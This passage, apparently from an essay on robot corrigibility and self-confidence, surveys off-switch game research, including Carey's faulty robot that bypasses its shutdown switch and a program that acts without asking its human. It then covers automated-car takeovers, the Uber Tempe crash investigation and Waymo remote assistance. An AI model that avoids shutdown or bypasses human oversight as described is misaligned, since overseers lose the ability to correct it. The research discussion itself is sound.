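Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch is needed most when the robot's software contains an error, which is exactly when the theorems no longer apply. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot pursues a human's goals without knowing them fully.)

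In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No other case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human orders. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it. The faulty robot prefers the risky path whichever outcome it would bring, so the information in an order to shut down wouldn't change its choice.

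If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can achieve an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe path and shutting down any robot that takes the other one. But a faulty robot that finds a way to bypass the point where the switch works will take it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, a sound robot also shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the robot expects from carrying on, the robot stays within reach of the switch only if the detour would reduce its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for agents that maximize expected reward under their beliefs, in a setting where the programmed reward is positive even in catastrophic states.

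Carey also gives a counterexample to the test with the first ten orders. A robot's software might record a good action and a bad one as the same action. Each time the human orders the good one, the robot's prediction looks correct, so it passes the test and then carries out the bad action indefinitely. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the software is wrong, but leaves open how to give the robot no reason to avoid such a module.

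*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being about whether disobedience is a feature or a bug. Both sides accept the mathematics but differ on how likely designers are to get the robot's model right. Milli and colleagues themselves want robots to err towards obedience for now.

Even a robot that never interferes with its off switch can be impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a person and a robot who are building a shape and have one block each left to place. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot gives this a probability of only 0.3. The person goes first and places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so it expects someone who wanted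 the other shape to start at the side half the time. The probability therefore rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46, and the robot puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds the side block. Either way, they build the wrong shape, and this happens whenever the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability of more than 2/3.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal, so that a block at the side means "both at the side" and a block on top means the other shape. The person can then correct the robot at once, whatever it believed before. But someone who wants the other shape and doesn't know this code may well start by placing a block at the side, and the robot would misunderstand them. The results come from calculations with an ideal partner, so they do not show how often real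 people would follow the code.

### When the human knows less than the robot

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, a program has code that should delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running but not which version the code suits, and the program knows only the second. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

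| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where agreeing yields −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it yields +2, for an overall average of 1. The program does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern and decide correctly, which raises the average to 7/4. The best policy can therefore bypass the human even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the program's goals.

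If the program could tell the human which code it had, the human could decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot that can report everything it observes can always leave the decision to a rational human. Giving the human only part of the missing information has less predictable effects. In a variant of the example where the human learns the exact version number instead of only its first digit, the average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the program asks less often. Allowing the program a few more messages can also make it ask less often. This is not a loss within the model, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not capture everything the human wants.

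Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list conditions that together ensure a preference-learning agent shuts down when it should. These include the agent knowing what the human observes and the human never requesting an unnecessary shutdown, neither of which is easy to guarantee in practice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it will learn the human's actual preferences.

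Other designs depend less on the robot's doubts. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and it learns to ask from the rewards it receives rather than from uncertainty about what the human values. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) asks for confirmation before it obeys, to guard against human mistakes. This can help when a mistake would do serious harm. If throwing out needed papers were worth −50, the probability that the papers are rubbish were 0.6, and the owner erred 10% of the time, waiting for one approval would be worth 0.16. Requiring two approvals would be worth about 1.74 if the owner's mistakes were independent, but the second request would add nothing if the owner clicked "yes" both times out of habit.

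### Confidence about goals and confidence about skill

The robot's reason for being unsure does not change the calculation. Suppose the desk robot knows that the owner wants a vase moved but estimates that it has only a 0.6 chance of carrying it safely, with the same values of +4 and −5. Acting is again worth 0.4 and waiting 2.4 − 4.4*e*. Overconfidence also has the same effect, and a model that leaves something out causes the same harm, whether the omission is the owner's wish for privacy or the weight of the vase.

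How far the robot should trust the human's answer depends on the question. Owners usually know whether they need their papers, so *e* might be 0.05, which makes waiting worth 2.18. They may have no idea whether the robot's grip will hold. If they can only guess, *e* is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.2 and the robot should act. The robot has the same confidence in both cases but should ask only about the papers. A single score for trust in the human, like the one on the blasting arm, cannot represent this difference. The claim that waiting is never worse is plausible for questions about what people want but much weaker for questions about what a robot can do. In the tunnel study, for example, novices' interventions brought no statistically significant gain.

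When a robot doubts its skill, the human can also take over the task, whereas in the off-switch game they can only allow the action or stop it. An owner who cannot judge the robot's grip may still be good at carrying vases. If they would succeed nine times out of ten, a takeover is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1, before counting their effort. The owner's own chance of success therefore matters as well as their judgement of the robot, as in the expected-value rule, whereas a robot that doubts its goals may only need an answer from the owner.

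The two kinds of confidence also need different tests. Engineers can compare a robot's stated chance of carrying a vase with how often it succeeds over many attempts. Evidence about goals comes mostly from people's orders and reactions. The robot interprets these with the same model that may be wrong, as in Carey's example of the two confused actions. This may be partly why the delivery truck's designers had no computation for alignment quality.

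A robot can get better at lifting through practice without learning what its owner wants. If it carries out 99% of its actions correctly but has only a 60% chance of having understood its owner, its chance of doing the right thing is about 59%, assuming the two are independent. A robot that considered only the 99% would see almost no reason to wait and give its owner a chance to switch it off.

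## Automated cars and the people who take over from them

Someone who takes over from an automated car may have only a few seconds to think, unlike the owner of the desk robot, who could think before answering. Automated cars also drive on public roads, so accident investigators and regulators have examined what happens when the car or the person misjudges the car's competence.

### Two ways to divide the watching

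In one arrangement, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and intervenes if the car makes a mistake. The driver's trust affects the result because it influences how often they look at the road and what they do when they see a problem. A driver who is looking elsewhere cannot apply the expected-value rule for a change of control.

In conditional automation, the driver may do something else, such as read, but the car has to recognize when it is approaching its limits and issue a takeover request. If the car's self-confidence is too high, it won't issue the request, and the driver will probably not notice the danger either.

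The request also has to give the driver enough time to respond. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator in Delft issued it seven seconds before the car would have run into a collision ahead. A car at 100 km/h covers about 194 metres in that time. The researchers varied the traffic and what drivers were doing before the request. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes two more simulator studies. One varied where the request appeared, and the other gave drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds to respond.

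The simulated cars in these experiments always requested a takeover when they reached their limits, because the researchers set the timing in advance. The experiments therefore test how people respond to a request, but not whether a real car would make one at the right time. In Delft, a request also came within the first minute of each of the nine sessions, so participants soon knew to expect it. Someone whose car has not made a request for months could well respond more slowly.

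### Cars that display their uncertainty

A car can also show its confidence falling before a takeover becomes necessary. Helldin and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator in 2013, using seven bars on the instrument panel to show how well the car could drive itself. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster when they had to than drivers without the display, even though they had spent more time on other tasks. They also trusted the car less.

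In another simulator experiment, a single symbol showed that the automation was uncertain. Drivers who saw it had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, and they knew more about its fallibility. They also trusted the car more. Takeovers improved in both experiments, but trust rose in this one and fell in the other. The drivers who saw the symbol may have given the car credit for its warnings, as people seem to have done with the faulty scout robot.

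*Automation Transparency* reports a simulator study that displayed several levels of uncertainty. Drivers changed where they looked according to the level displayed, and their takeovers were safer. However, the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks, which is a serious drawback if the purpose of automation is to free people for those tasks. Drivers in Helldin's study did more of their other tasks, so the benefit may depend on how much attention the display needs.

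*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers in a simulator who had more trust in the automation gave less attention to monitoring it. Experiments with plant operators found the same in the 1990s.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

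The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The table comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
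| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. Whenever the type changed, the system discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. So although the sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, the software kept discarding the positions that showed she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from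 a crosswalk.

The repeated changes were a sign that the system could not identify what it was detecting. A robot that monitored its own competence could have responded by slowing down or asking for help. Uber's system instead replaced each prediction with the next and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The system planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. It then suppressed emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, either the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. After that second, the system could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not programmed it to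 brake hard just to soften an impact. It planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its standard system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations, and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on, removed the one-second delay, and changed its own software to keep an object's past locations when it reclassified the object.

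The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked after it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

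The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and still stop in time. This seems conservative because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop. A car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed, so an attentive driver would have had about one second more.

Nineteen minutes earlier, the operator had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. If she had taken three seconds again, she would have needed an alert about 5.1 seconds before impact by the NTSB's method, or 4.1 seconds with the correction. An alert at the first change of classification, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have been early enough by either calculation. But one earlier takeover is weak evidence of how fast she would have braked for a pedestrian, and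 a system that sounded an alarm whenever a classification changed might have given so many false alarms that operators ignored them.

### What the operator believed about the car

The investigation found that the operator was not watching and that the system alerted her too late. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the inadequate monitoring of an automated system, usually one that seldom fails. She had some reason to expect a safe trip, since she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

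That makes over-trust a plausible explanation, but nobody measured her trust. The video shows only partial reliance, since she looked down for about a third of the time. She may have thought the car could handle the road, but she may also have expected her supervisors not to notice, because they rarely reviewed the videos of her. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had identified 18 other operators who broke its phone policy. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had also carried a second employee, who might have objected to her watching the television show.

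Alternatively, she may have relied on the car to warn her, as it had earlier that evening. She would then have been trusting the car's self-confidence rather than its driving. That trust would have been misplaced, because Uber had designed the system to stay silent at the start of an emergency. She and other operators said they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so she knew about the hazard, though perhaps not about the software's weakness.

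The NTSB cites research which found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. As an invented example, suppose a car mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and its driver catches 90% of these mistakes. One hazard in 10,000 then gets past both. If an improved car mishandles only one in 4,000, but the driver relaxes and catches only 60% of the mistakes, one hazard in 10,000 still gets past both, so the road is no safer.

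### Robotaxis that ask for advice

A robotaxi has no driver on board to notice a mistake. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote staff, but they do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car contacts them when it needs information and can use or reject their advice. The arrangement therefore depends on the car's self-confidence, much as conditional automation does, but the person usually answers a question instead of taking control.

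Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes a similar system for driverless trucks. If nobody answers a request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter in the same set of company replies adds that its cars keep driving while they wait and usually resolve the question before an agent answers. Waymo staff can also use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company says it has never used the tool outside training. Tesla gives remote staff more control, letting them drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

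Markey had asked seven companies how often their vehicles need such help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number reveals little about the car, which may ask for context even when it could proceed confidently. The objection is fair, since frequent requests could mean either that the car drives badly or that its designers made it cautious. But that is a reason to publish more figures, including how often an answer changed the car's plan and how often the answer was wrong.

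Waymo's staffing figures are not enough to determine how often its cars get help. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If a request took 30 seconds of an agent's time and agents were busy half the time, the cars would get help about once every 6 miles. If agents were busy 5% of the time, it would be about once every 57 miles. Both rates are consistent with what Waymo has published.

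Waymo also reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. If the comparison is sound, it is good evidence that the service is competent overall. It does not show whether the cars request help at the right moments, since a car could have few serious crashes and still request help far too often. The companies' replies also do not measure how much remote staff trust the cars, although an agent who expects most requests to be routine may check the camera images less carefully. In March 2026, Markey called for federal oversight of remote assistance (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

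### A school bus and a wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". According to the NTSB, the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

The car was right to request help, but the human answered incorrectly. Markey's office cites the case in doubting the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. That doubt is justified, although Waymo's letter mainly describes cars refusing an unsafe path. A false statement about a bus's signals may be harder for the software to reject, because the signals were what the car had asked about.

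The car could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts the chance of active signals at 70% and that agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance is

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11.

An 11% chance of driving past a bus that is loading children is too high when the alternative is a short wait, so the car should look again or ask a second agent. If its estimate before asking had been 30%, the same answer would have lowered it to about 2%.

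Other cars may not have requested human help when they should have. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had already opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after an incident in Atlanta that September. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another pass after the recall, on 25 March 2026, and cars that drove past lowered railway crossing arms.

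Overconfidence could explain these incidents, because a car that is wrongly sure it may proceed has no reason to contact anyone. But an illegal pass can also follow a justified request, as happened in January. To tell the two apart, investigators need each incident's record of requests and answers, which a count of violations does not include.

### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that this is safe. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

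Each request may have been sensible on its own, but the power cut lowered many cars' confidence at the same moment. Suppose 3,000 cars share 70 agents, each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents are busy. If every car sends three requests an hour instead, the work requires 75 agents, and the queue grows for as long as the outage lasts. The burden of a request, which the expected-value rule includes in *c*, therefore depends on how many other cars are sending requests. A fleet could allow for this by having its cars request help only with more serious uncertainties when the queue is long.

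Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A comment from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School points out that staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and extra staff cannot help a car that cannot connect to them.
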